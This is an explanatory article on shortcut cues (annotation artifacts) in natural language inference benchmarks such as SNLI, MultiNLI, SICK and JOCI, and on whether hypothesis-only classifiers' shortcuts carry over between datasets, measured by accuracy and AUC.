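# Whether Shortcuts Learned from One Benchmark Carry Over to Benchmarks Built Differently

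## How benchmarks are built and how shortcuts enter them

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed dataset of questions with agreed answers. Researchers train a model on one part and score it on another, and they usually treat the score as a measure of an ability, such as recognising objects or understanding sentences. This interpretation fails when the dataset contains a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answers in that dataset but does not determine them in the task the dataset is meant to represent. A model that has learned the cue can score well without having the ability. In a second dataset built differently for the same task, the cue may still predict the answers, be unrelated to them, or point to the wrong ones.

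*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) tested a classifier that had to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. The classifier saw only the second sentence, so it could learn only the cues there. It learned a good deal from SNLI, a large dataset whose sentences people had written to order. Zhang and colleagues then tried it on two datasets for which programs had paired the sentences and people had supplied only the labels. It still did better than guessing on SICK, but not on JOCI.

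### The task

In natural language inference (NLI), which older papers call recognising textual entailment, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must classify the relationship between them. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, define three labels. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis cannot be false when the premise is true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis is false whenever the premise is true. The pair is neutral if the truth of the premise does not determine whether the hypothesis is true.

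*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an SNLI premise with its three hypotheses. The premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock." It is neutral towards the claim that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and it contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

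Another approach is to keep the hypothesis fixed and change the premise, as Tsuchiya (2018) does in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*. For the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool," the label is entailment if the premise has two boys swimming there, contradiction if it has two women swimming there, and neutral if it has two girls playing basketball. The hypothesis alone therefore doesn't determine the label. A hypothesis-only classifier, which receives no premises, should do no better than the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. If it does better, the hypotheses contain cues to the label. The same reasoning applies to any partial-input classifier, a model that gets too little of each example to do the task.

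### Three ways to build an NLI dataset

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) classifies NLI datasets as elicited, judged or recast, depending on how their makers produced the sentence pairs.

In an elicited dataset, people write a hypothesis to fit a given label. The two largest NLI datasets of the period were built this way. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Some 2,500 crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) wrote its hypotheses in response to photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from nearly the same writing task, with premises from ten genres, including fiction,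 telephone calls and travel guides.

In a judged dataset, people label existing pairs rather than write new ones. SICK has about 10,000 pairs, which its makers derived by rule from image and video descriptions. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016) presents JOCI, in which people rated machine-generated hypotheses from impossible to very likely. Its makers chose this design partly to avoid the bias that comes from asking people to write hypotheses.

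A recast dataset is built from annotations made for another purpose. A pronoun dataset, for example, records that "they" means the dogs in "People raise dogs because they are obedient." Replacing the pronoun with "dogs" produces an entailed hypothesis, while replacing it with "people" produces one that does not follow. Recasting is attractive because the expensive human work has already been done. Earlier work used the term only for automatic conversion, but *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (2018) also includes pairs that people converted by hand.

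### What people write when they write to order

SNLI workers read a photo's caption and wrote three alternatives, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch."

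Gururangan and colleagues found these strategies throughout the finished dataset. Entailed hypotheses often use generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", because the quick way to write something certainly true is to say less than the caption does. They also replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add details missing from the caption, such as a purpose ("to catch a stick"), a cause, an adjective ("tall" or "sad") or a superlative ("favorite"). Contradictions often use "nobody", "no" and "never", or say that the person in the photo is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity a photo can show. The word "cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

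Hypothesis length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the caption.

Patterns like these are annotation artifacts, shortcuts that come from the people or programs that wrote or labelled the data. None of the sentences is wrong, but Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem is the mix of examples, which has too many contradictions of one sort and too many neutral hypotheses of another.

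Negation is an awkward case because it is a natural way to contradict someone. Potts still counts it as an artifact in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, because one could build a dataset in which negation is associated with the other labels, and human readers would have no trouble with it. That seems the right test, since "No dogs are indoors" can follow from a premise as easily as it can contradict one.

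Poliak and colleagues measure how far a single word gives the label away by the share of its occurrences that fall under that label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In their SNLI counts, "sleeping" occurs 108 times and scores 0.88 for contradiction, which corresponds to 95 contradictions. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a word with no link to the label would score near 0.33. "Nobody" occurs 52 times and scores 1.00. They call such words give-aways. In MPE, a judged dataset that also draws on photo captions, the most frequent word on their contradiction list is "sitting", which scores only 0.51.

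No single word accounts for much of the signal, though. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the count on 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times with a score of 0.84, so the rule "sleeping means contradiction" is right about 1,467 times but applies to only 1.3% of the pairs. A simple classifier restricted to the ten most informative words barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The signal is spread across many weak cues, so it is hard to remove by deleting a few words.

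Benchmark examples written by language models can contain shortcuts, as those written by crowd workers do. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the training set generated by GPT-4.

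### The first measurements

Potts says that Leonid Keselman, a student in his Stanford course, noticed in 2016 that hypothesis-only models did surprisingly well. Three groups independently published the result in 2018.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that works from single words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly without any premises, compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% for genres that do not, against baselines of about 35%.

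Tsuchiya used an even simpler method, Naive Bayes, which scores each label by multiplying measures of how typical each word is of that label. It scored 63.3% on SNLI. When trained and tested on SICK, it scored 56.7%, exactly the majority baseline.

Poliak and colleagues tested the most datasets, training a neural hypothesis-only classifier on each of ten. It clearly beat the majority baseline on six. The scores below are for test data, except those for MultiNLI, which are for the development set drawn from the same genres as the training data.

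| Dataset | Construction | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR (properties of participants in events) | recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail (school science) | judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
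| MPE (four-caption premises) | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Add-one RTE (inserted adjectives) | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR (pronouns) | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Poliak and colleagues report no general trend by construction method, and the table could hardly establish one, since it includes only two elicited datasets, one modelled on the other. The vocabulary is better evidence that elicitation introduces cues, because it closely matches the writing task. Judged and recast datasets can also have cues, of other kinds. In FN+, a program swapped words for supposed paraphrases, and the bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences, so bad grammar became a sign of "not entailed". In a sample of 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled "not entailed", only 20% were grammatical.

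On SPR, the hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published result for a model with access to the premises (80.6%). Many SPR hypotheses have the form "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can label these correctly without a premise by knowing that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, and using that knowledge is arguably not a shortcut. A partial-input score above the baseline shows that part of the example carries information about the label, but someone has to read the examples to find out whether that information is an artifact or knowledge of the world.

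A score at the baseline is also weak evidence that a benchmark has no shortcuts. Tsuchiya's SICK classifier answered "neutral" for 4,919 of 4,927 test pairs, so it had learned little beyond which label is most common. Yet Marelli and colleagues report that one team in their competition could detect 86.4% of SICK's contradictions by checking for negative words, though they do not report how many other pairs this check would wrongly flag. A weak classifier may miss such a cue when it has 4,500 training pairs and fewer than 15% of them are contradictions. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) summarises the later literature as showing that partial-input scores set a lower bound on the information available, and that a high score does not prove that a full model, which sees the whole example, uses that information.

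Tsuchiya had direct evidence on that last point. He trained a neural network on complete SNLI pairs, and it scored 76.8%. When he replaced every word of the test premises with a blank symbol, it still scored 54.1%, about 20 points above the majority baseline. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap is consistent with reliance on artifacts, but the easy examples might also be easier in other ways, so I give more weight to Tsuchiya's result.

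RoBERTa, a pretrained language model newer than the 2018 models, also relied on this shortcut. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), it scored below chance on hard hypotheses when the premises carried no information, as one would expect of a model that answers from the hypothesis.

Benchmark builders now run the same kind of check on image and video benchmarks. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that training a language model on the text of these benchmarks, with the pictures withheld, raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench.

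### Why a random split hides the problem

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on examples it was not trained on, which they typically get by splitting one collection at random. This can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned a shortcut, because the pattern the shortcut relies on appears in both parts. If 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" in the whole collection are contradictions, then about 84% of them are contradictions in both the training and test parts. A model that has learned to label all such hypotheses as contradictions will therefore be right on about 84% of them in the test.

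In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched the labels, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which one the network learned.

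*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports a medical case with the same structure. Researchers trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in children from properties of the X-ray files, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, without the images themselves. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 under cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one pool of data into training and test parts, but 0.496 on the separate official test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two diagnoses, so chance is 0.5.

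More careful splits help somewhat. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption in only one part of SNLI, so a model cannot benefit from having seen a test premise in training, but the hypotheses in every part still come from the same writing task. Data can also be split by writer. In *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020), a study of questions about television clips, researchers trained on questions from nine annotators and tested on questions from a tenth, and performance fell in nine of ten splits. Models evidently learn some habits of particular writers. Shortcuts that come from instructions shared by all the writers would survive a split by writer. They would also survive a change of subject matter. For example, fastText lost only 1.6 points on MultiNLI when the genres were new.

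*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) tested models on deliberately unfavourable splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even the worst of these splits often underestimated models' errors on newly collected data of the same kind. The paper recommends using several independent test sets instead. To reveal shortcuts, these test sets must also differ in how people or programs made the examples, since a second elicited dataset may well contain the same give-away words as the first.

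## How to measure whether a shortcut carries over to another dataset

A model learns from a source dataset and is tested on a target dataset that was built differently. Its score on the target is hard to interpret without knowing whether the shortcut helps, hurts or has little effect there. Zhang and colleagues call the cues that a classifier learns from SNLI or MultiNLI predictive, nearly neutral or misleading on a given target. Comparing two proportions gives these terms exact definitions.

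### Predictive, neutral and misleading

Let *a* be a cue, such as a negative word in the hypothesis, and *y* a label, such as contradiction. P(a | y) is the share of examples with label *y* that contain the cue, and P(a | not y) is the share of all other examples that contain it. If the cue points to *y* in the source, the difference P(a | y) − P(a | not y) is positive there. The sign of the same difference in the target gives the outcome:

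- **Predictive:** the difference is positive, as in the source.
- **Neutral:** the difference is zero.
- **Misleading:** the difference is negative, so the cue points away from *y*.

A cue that never occurs in the target is also neutral, since both shares are zero, but it can still lower a model's score. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, made a toy dataset in which one string of letters entails another if both start with the same letter. They added a "c" to every entailed string, but only in the training data. An ordinary model learned to answer "true" if there was a "c" and "false" otherwise, so it did no better than guessing on test data without the "c".

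Poliak and colleagues found give-away words using p(label | word), which conditions the other way round and changes with the frequency of the label. Suppose negation occurs in 40% of contradictions and 10% of other pairs. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, 67% of the pairs with negation are contradictions. If only 15% of all pairs are contradictions, the figure falls to 41%, even though the writers still use negation equally often in each kind of pair. The two measures always agree on the sign of the association if one compares p(label | word) with the label's overall share in the same dataset.

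In a finite sample the difference is almost never exactly zero, so one needs a test for whether it could be due to chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word carried no information (a third in SNLI). A word that goes with contradiction 40% of the time has a z of 1.4 if it occurs 100 times and 14 if it occurs 10,000 times. The same association can thus escape notice in a small target and be unmistakable in a large one, so it is worth reporting its size as well as its significance.

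Weak associations can matter if the words are common. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned (trained further) on SNLI. On average, it gave a label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for words with a high z for that label than for words with a low one.

### Testing the datasets with a partial-input classifier

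Researchers often don't know in advance which cues to count. The first procedure lets a classifier find them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual version, which trains and tests the classifier on a single dataset. The version for two datasets goes as follows:

1. Choose the part to keep, such as the hypothesis.
2. Train a classifier on that part of the source examples, and check that it does better than guessing on source examples it has not seen. If it does not, it has found no shortcut to trace.
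3. Run the classifier on the same part of the target examples without further training, converting its answers if the target uses different labels.
4. Compare the result with that of a classifier that has no information about the label.
5. Train a second classifier on the target's own partial inputs.

Belinkov and colleagues included the fifth step to help explain a failure. If the second classifier succeeds where the first failed, the target has cues, but not the ones learned from the source. If both fail, that part of the target may have no cues, or the classifiers may be too weak to find them.

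This procedure measures a relationship between two datasets. Proebsting and Poliak applied it in both directions to every pair among SNLI and three datasets written by language models. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a positive result does not identify the cues.

A partial-input baseline misses any cue outside the part of the input it keeps. Feng and colleagues showed this by making three copies of every SNLI example, one for each label, and replacing the premise in each copy with the name of that copy's label. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot beat chance on this dataset, because each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, but a full model can label every example correctly by reading the premise.

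Real data has subtler cases. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. Given the noun "camera", it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. In the similar training examples the researchers retrieved, children near a camera were smiling. The noun alone does not contradict the hypothesis, so this is also a shortcut, but it can only be detected by looking at "camera" and "crying" together.

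### Accuracy and AUC can disagree

In 2019 two groups tested whether SNLI's shortcuts carry over to SICK and reached opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues, who measured AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), found that the shortcuts were predictive on SICK. Belinkov and colleagues, who compared accuracy with the majority baseline, inferred that SICK's cues were different from SNLI's.

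Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, explain that AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the classifier is systematically wrong. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the examples, so it does not require a threshold for deciding when to answer "contradiction". With two labels, it also does not depend on how common each one is.

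For a cue that is either present or absent, AUC follows directly from the two proportions in the definition. Write p for P(a | y) and q for P(a | not y). The positive example ranks higher if it has the cue and the negative one does not, which has probability p(1 − q). The two tie if both have the cue or neither does, and a tie counts as half. The sum is

AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 0.5 + (p − q) / 2

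so AUC is above, at or below 0.5 exactly when the cue is predictive, neutral or misleading.

A target dataset might have 1,000 pairs, of which 150 are contradictions. Negation occurs in 40% of the contradictions (60 pairs) and 10% of the rest (85 pairs). The rule "negation means contradiction" correctly classifies those 60 contradictions and the 765 non-contradictions without negation, so its accuracy is 82.5%. Always answering "not a contradiction" scores 85%. The shortcut's AUC is 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.10)/2 = 0.65, above the chance level of 0.5, so it has carried over even though its accuracy is below that baseline. The table repeats the calculation for a neutral and a misleading cue.

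| Outcome in the target | Contradictions with negation | Other pairs with negation | Accuracy of the rule | Majority baseline | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 40% | 10% | 82.5% | 85% | 0.65 |
| Neutral | 10% | 10% | 78.0% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 4% | 10% | 77.1% | 85% | 0.47 |

The rule falls short of the baseline in all three rows. It would beat the baseline only if more than half of the pairs with negation were contradictions. With these label frequencies, negation would have to occur in at least 57% of the contradictions, nearly six times its rate in the other pairs. If instead half of the 1,000 pairs were contradictions, the predictive cue would score 65% against a baseline of 50%, though its AUC would not change. Accuracy above the majority baseline is good evidence that a shortcut carries over, but accuracy below it is compatible with any of the three outcomes.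 Belinkov and colleagues' comparison therefore cannot establish that SICK's cues differ from SNLI's.

The misleading row also shows that an AUC slightly below 0.5 may rest on very little data. Only 91 pairs contain negation, and six of them are contradictions, compared with about 14 expected from the overall rate. The formula of Gardner and colleagues gives a z of −2.2. That is fair evidence if one chose negation in advance, but not if one picked it as the most extreme of thousands of words.

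More general comparisons of metrics also favour measures that don't depend on label frequencies. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that, of the metrics it examined, only AUC was mostly independent of label frequencies. In the simulations of *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024), accuracy became more distorted as one of two labels became more common, but balanced accuracy did not. For a yes-or-no cue, balanced accuracy equals AUC.

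However, AUC does not measure how much a shortcut would raise a model's score. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) warns that AUC may not predict a classifier's accuracy in use. In the worked example, for instance, the cue is predictive, but a model that followed the rule would do worse than one that never answered "contradiction".

The choice of metric can still make results hard to interpret. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, gave two language models only the hypotheses. They had F1 scores between 21% and 29%. F1 combines how often a model's answers for a label are right with how many of that label's examples it finds. Since random guessing would score 33.3%, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But if the labels are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, a model that always gives the same answer scores only 16.7%.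 The low scores might therefore mean only that the models favoured one answer when they had no premise. An AUC for each label would be more informative.

### Other sources of distortion

Datasets for the same task often have different labels, and converting between them can make a source cue look weaker or even misleading. Belinkov and colleagues had to convert SNLI's three labels for several target datasets. Where the target has only "entailed" and "not entailed", they counted both neutral and contradiction as "not entailed", so a cue that only distinguishes those two labels no longer matters. JOCI rates hypotheses from 1 to 5, and the usual conversion makes 1 a contradiction, 2 through 4 neutral and 5 an entailment. A hypothesis rated 2, one step above impossible, therefore counts as neutral, although an SNLI worker might well have written it as a contradiction.

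With three labels, AUC can also be calculated in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for each label and reported the mean, which can hide opposite results. If the AUC is 0.62 for contradiction, 0.50 for entailment and 0.38 for neutral, the mean is 0.50 and the shortcuts seem neither to help nor to hurt. Comparing one label with all the others also makes the AUC depend on how common those other labels are. If negation occurs in 40% of contradictions, 20% of neutral pairs and 5% of entailed ones, the AUC for contradiction is 0.64 when the other pairs are half neutral and half entailed, but 0.61 when nine-tenths of them are neutral. Hand and Till avoid this dependence by calculating AUC for each pair of labels and averaging the results, but that average can also hide opposite results.

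The target dataset may contain the same kind of cue in different words. If the source's writers contradict a premise with "nobody" and the target's writers do it with "fails to", a classifier that has learned only the word "nobody" will miss the target's cue. A reviewer raised this problem with Belinkov and colleagues, who replied that their classifier's pretrained word embeddings might reduce it. These embeddings represent words used in similar ways as similar lists of numbers. They probably help with close synonyms, but less with a cue such as sentence length or an added purpose clause.

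Some target datasets mix examples made in different ways, so the overall result depends on the mixture. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and identifies where it went wrong. One of them, AFTraj, has 108 errors that its builders injected and 55 that agents made on their own. A simple classifier that read only one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. Its overall score of 50.3% therefore depends as much on the proportions of the two kinds of error as on the cues. The injected and natural errors also came partly from different kinds of task, so the gap between them may partly reflect that difference.

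### Testing whether a model depends on the shortcut

A model may not use a shortcut even if it predicts the label perfectly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis but rewrote its premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara.

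RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, scored 91% on the normal test set and about 73% on the 300 rewritten examples. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have given the same answers as before the rewrite, so RoBERTa was using the premise. But it got only 42% right on the examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment, so the paper's title is too strong.

The second procedure measures this dependence for one named cue. One divides a test set into examples where the cue gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one, and then compares a full model's accuracy on the two parts. The hard and easy parts of SNLI come from a similar split, made with a classifier in place of a named cue. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, developed a version for question answering:

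1. Write a program that measures the suspected cue in each example, such as the number of words between the answer and the nearest word from the question.
2. Choose a threshold and divide the test set at that value.
3. Draw 800 examples at random from each part and score the model on them, and repeat this 100 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores for each part. The measured dependence is the distance between the two ranges, or zero if they overlap.

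They choose the threshold that gives the largest distance they find, and treat that distance as a lower bound because another threshold might give a larger one. But if the search uses the same examples as the final measurement, it can also pick up chance differences.

One part may simply be harder than the other, as with SNLI's easy and hard examples, so Mikula and colleagues calculated the same gap for human annotators. The annotators' scores differed considerably between the two parts only when the split was by answer length, probably because it is harder to say exactly where a long answer begins and ends. A gap can also shrink because the model has got worse on the easier part. If its score there falls from 90% to 75% while its score on the harder part stays at 70%, the gap falls from 20 points to 5 even though the model hasn't improved on either part. Mikula and colleagues therefore also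 report the model's score on the part where it does worse.

In NLI, the pairs a shortcut rule gets right and those it gets wrong can also have different mixes of labels. In the predictive version of the worked example, the negation rule is wrong about 90 contradictions without negation and 85 other pairs with it. Contradictions make up 51% of the pairs it gets wrong but only 7% of those it gets right. A model that is bad at contradictions for any reason would therefore show a gap between the two groups. It is safer to compare contradictions with and without negation, and then do the same for the other labels.

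Sometimes a cue is right so often that there are too few examples where it fails to test models on. In another benchmark that Xu and Gao studied, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 logs, so the cue failed in only one. They instead changed the cue by adding plausible reasoning after the error. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, which had scored at least 99.7%, lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, had scored below 60% and lost 4 and 9 points. All of these models could have used the shortcut, but only the fine-tuned ones depended heavily on it.

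## Shortcut-only classifiers tested across language inference datasets

In 2019, two groups trained hypothesis-only classifiers on elicited NLI datasets and tested them, without further training, on datasets built in other ways. The groups agree that shortcuts carry over between the elicited datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, and that shortcuts learned from SNLI do not help on JOCI. They disagree about SICK.

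### Results measured by AUC

Zhang and colleagues used a small network with one LSTM layer, which reads a sentence word by word, followed by three ordinary layers. Its word embeddings stayed fixed during training. They trained it on SNLI and, separately, on MultiNLI, and averaged the results of five runs with different random starting values. They measured performance by AUC, calculated for each label and averaged over the three.

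The evaluation used both MultiNLI development sets, one with the same genres as the training data ("matched") and one with new genres ("mismatched"). It also used all of SICK, but only the part of JOCI that pairs SNLI premises with hypotheses generated from general knowledge. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* explains that the rest of JOCI includes pairs copied from SNLI and relabelled, which would have brought in SNLI's artifacts.

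| Tested on | Construction | AUC, trained on SNLI | AUC, trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 0.850 | 0.648 |
| MultiNLI, matched | elicited | 0.631 | 0.725 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | elicited | 0.640 | 0.725 |
| SICK | judged | 0.625 | 0.608 |
| JOCI (part) | judged | 0.508 | 0.459 |

Shortcuts learned from either of the two elicited datasets also predict labels in the other, though much less well than in the dataset they were learned from. The classifier trained on SNLI scores 0.350 above chance on SNLI and 0.131 to 0.140 above chance on MultiNLI, so it keeps a little under two fifths of its advantage. The classifier trained on MultiNLI scores 0.225 above chance on MultiNLI and keeps about two thirds of that advantage on SNLI.

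The shortcuts are also predictive on SICK, which Zhang and colleagues had not expected. The classifier trained on SNLI has an AUC of 0.625 on SICK, almost the same as on MultiNLI, even though annotators wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI but only labeled existing sentence pairs for SICK.

The classifier trained on SNLI did about as well as guessing on JOCI, and the one trained on MultiNLI did slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues call the first result nearly neutral and the second misleading. The MultiNLI classifier did better on the "hard" part of MultiNLI, where it scored 0.500, even though those examples were selected because a simpler hypothesis-only classifier had got them wrong.

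### Results measured by accuracy

Belinkov and colleagues trained on only one source, SNLI, but tested on far more targets, including the other nine datasets for which Poliak and colleagues had measured hypothesis-only accuracy. For each target, they compared the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI with that of one trained on the target itself and with the majority baseline.

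The classifier trained on SNLI scored below the majority baseline on every target except MultiNLI, where it scored about 10 points above the baseline, or roughly 45%. A classifier trained on MultiNLI scored about 55% on the same dataset. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that MultiNLI has biases similar to SNLI's and that the other targets have different ones.

They found the largest gap on SPR, the recast dataset with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient". The paper reports that the classifier trained on SNLI did over 50% worse there than one trained on SPR. If this is a relative difference, as the paper's "roughly 20%" for MultiNLI must be, the accuracy was below about 43%; if it means percentage points, it was below 37%. Either figure is far below SPR's majority baseline of 65.4%. But SPR has only two labels, so a classifier with no information about them could score anywhere from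 34.6% to 65.4%, depending on how often it chose the rarer one. The result shows that SNLI's cues are of no practical use on SPR, but not whether they are misleading, neutral or even weakly associated with the right labels.

On four targets (SICK, MPE, DPR and Add-one RTE), a classifier trained on the target's own hypotheses also did no better than the majority baseline. Belinkov and colleagues took this to mean that these datasets have no noticeable hypothesis-only biases. The AUCs reported by Zhang and colleagues contradict this for SICK, because classifiers not trained on SICK ranked its hypotheses better than chance. The hypotheses must therefore contain some information about the labels, which the classifier trained on SICK evidently failed to learn, as Tsuchiya's had.

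### Why the two groups disagree about SICK

The two results on SICK could both be correct, because a classifier's accuracy can fall below the majority baseline even when its shortcut carries over. Whether they are compatible depends on how unevenly SICK's labels are distributed and how well the shortcut works there.

*A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference* (2021) lists 5,595 neutral pairs in SICK, 2,821 entailments and 1,424 contradictions, or 56.9%, 28.7% and 14.5% of the total. Let r be the share of a label's pairs that the classifier labels correctly. Its accuracy on SICK is then

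accuracy = 0.569 × r(neutral) + 0.287 × r(entailment) + 0.145 × r(contradiction)

On MultiNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, each weight is close to one third. Suppose the classifier trained on SNLI gets 45% of each label's pairs right on both MultiNLI and SICK. Its overall accuracy is then 45% on both, which is about 10 points above MultiNLI's majority baseline of 35.5% and about 12 points below SICK's baseline of 56.9%. By Belinkov and colleagues' criterion, MultiNLI's biases would be similar to SNLI's and SICK's would be different, although the shortcut works equally well on both datasets.

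A hypothesis-only classifier scores 69.0% on SNLI, 35.7 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing randomly among three labels. By the same calculation, it would have to keep two thirds of that advantage to pass the majority baseline on SICK, but only 6% of it on MultiNLI. The table gives this share for the four targets with three labels, again assuming that the classifier does equally well on each label. The last column gives the accuracy of a full model, the pretrained language model BERT, which Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained on complete SNLI pairs in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*.

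| Target | Majority baseline (%) | Share of the advantage needed to pass it | Full BERT trained on SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (matched) | 35.5 | 6% | 74.4 |
| MPE | 42.4 | 25% | 69.5 |
| SICK | 56.9 | 66% | 57.1 |
| JOCI | 57.3 | 67% | 50.1 |

The shortcut passed the baseline on only one of these target datasets, the one with almost equal label frequencies. In Zhang and colleagues' AUCs, the classifier trained on SNLI keeps 36% of its advantage on SICK and 37% to 40% on MultiNLI. Shares of AUC and of accuracy are not exactly equivalent, but keeping this much of the advantage would be easily enough to pass the baseline on MultiNLI and far too little on SICK. The difference in metric and the label frequencies are therefore enough to explain the disagreement.

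Full models also struggle with SICK's baseline. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six full models on SNLI. The models scored 86% to 90% on SNLI but only 53.1% to 56.9% on SICK, where none beat the baseline of always answering "neutral". The best of the six, BERT, reached 75.5% on MultiNLI, so it had learned something from SNLI that was useful elsewhere. Because even a strong full model did not beat the baseline on SICK, a hypothesis-only classifier's failure to reach it is weak evidence about the cues.

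Other differences between the two experiments are less likely explanations. Both groups used recurrent networks with the same kind of pretrained word embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tested on all of SICK, but its test set has almost the same share of neutral pairs. Neither group had to convert labels, since SICK and SNLI use the same three.

However, the labels have slightly different meanings in the two datasets. Based on a sample of errors, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction, closer to the logical one. In SNLI, "A man with no tattoos is getting a massage" is labeled a contradiction of a caption about a man with a tattoo on his arm. That label is right only if both sentences are about the same man, which a strictly logical standard does not assume, so by that standard the pair is neutral. Hypotheses that an SNLI-trained classifier labels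 as contradictions may therefore be neutral in SICK, which would lower the classifier's accuracy and AUC.

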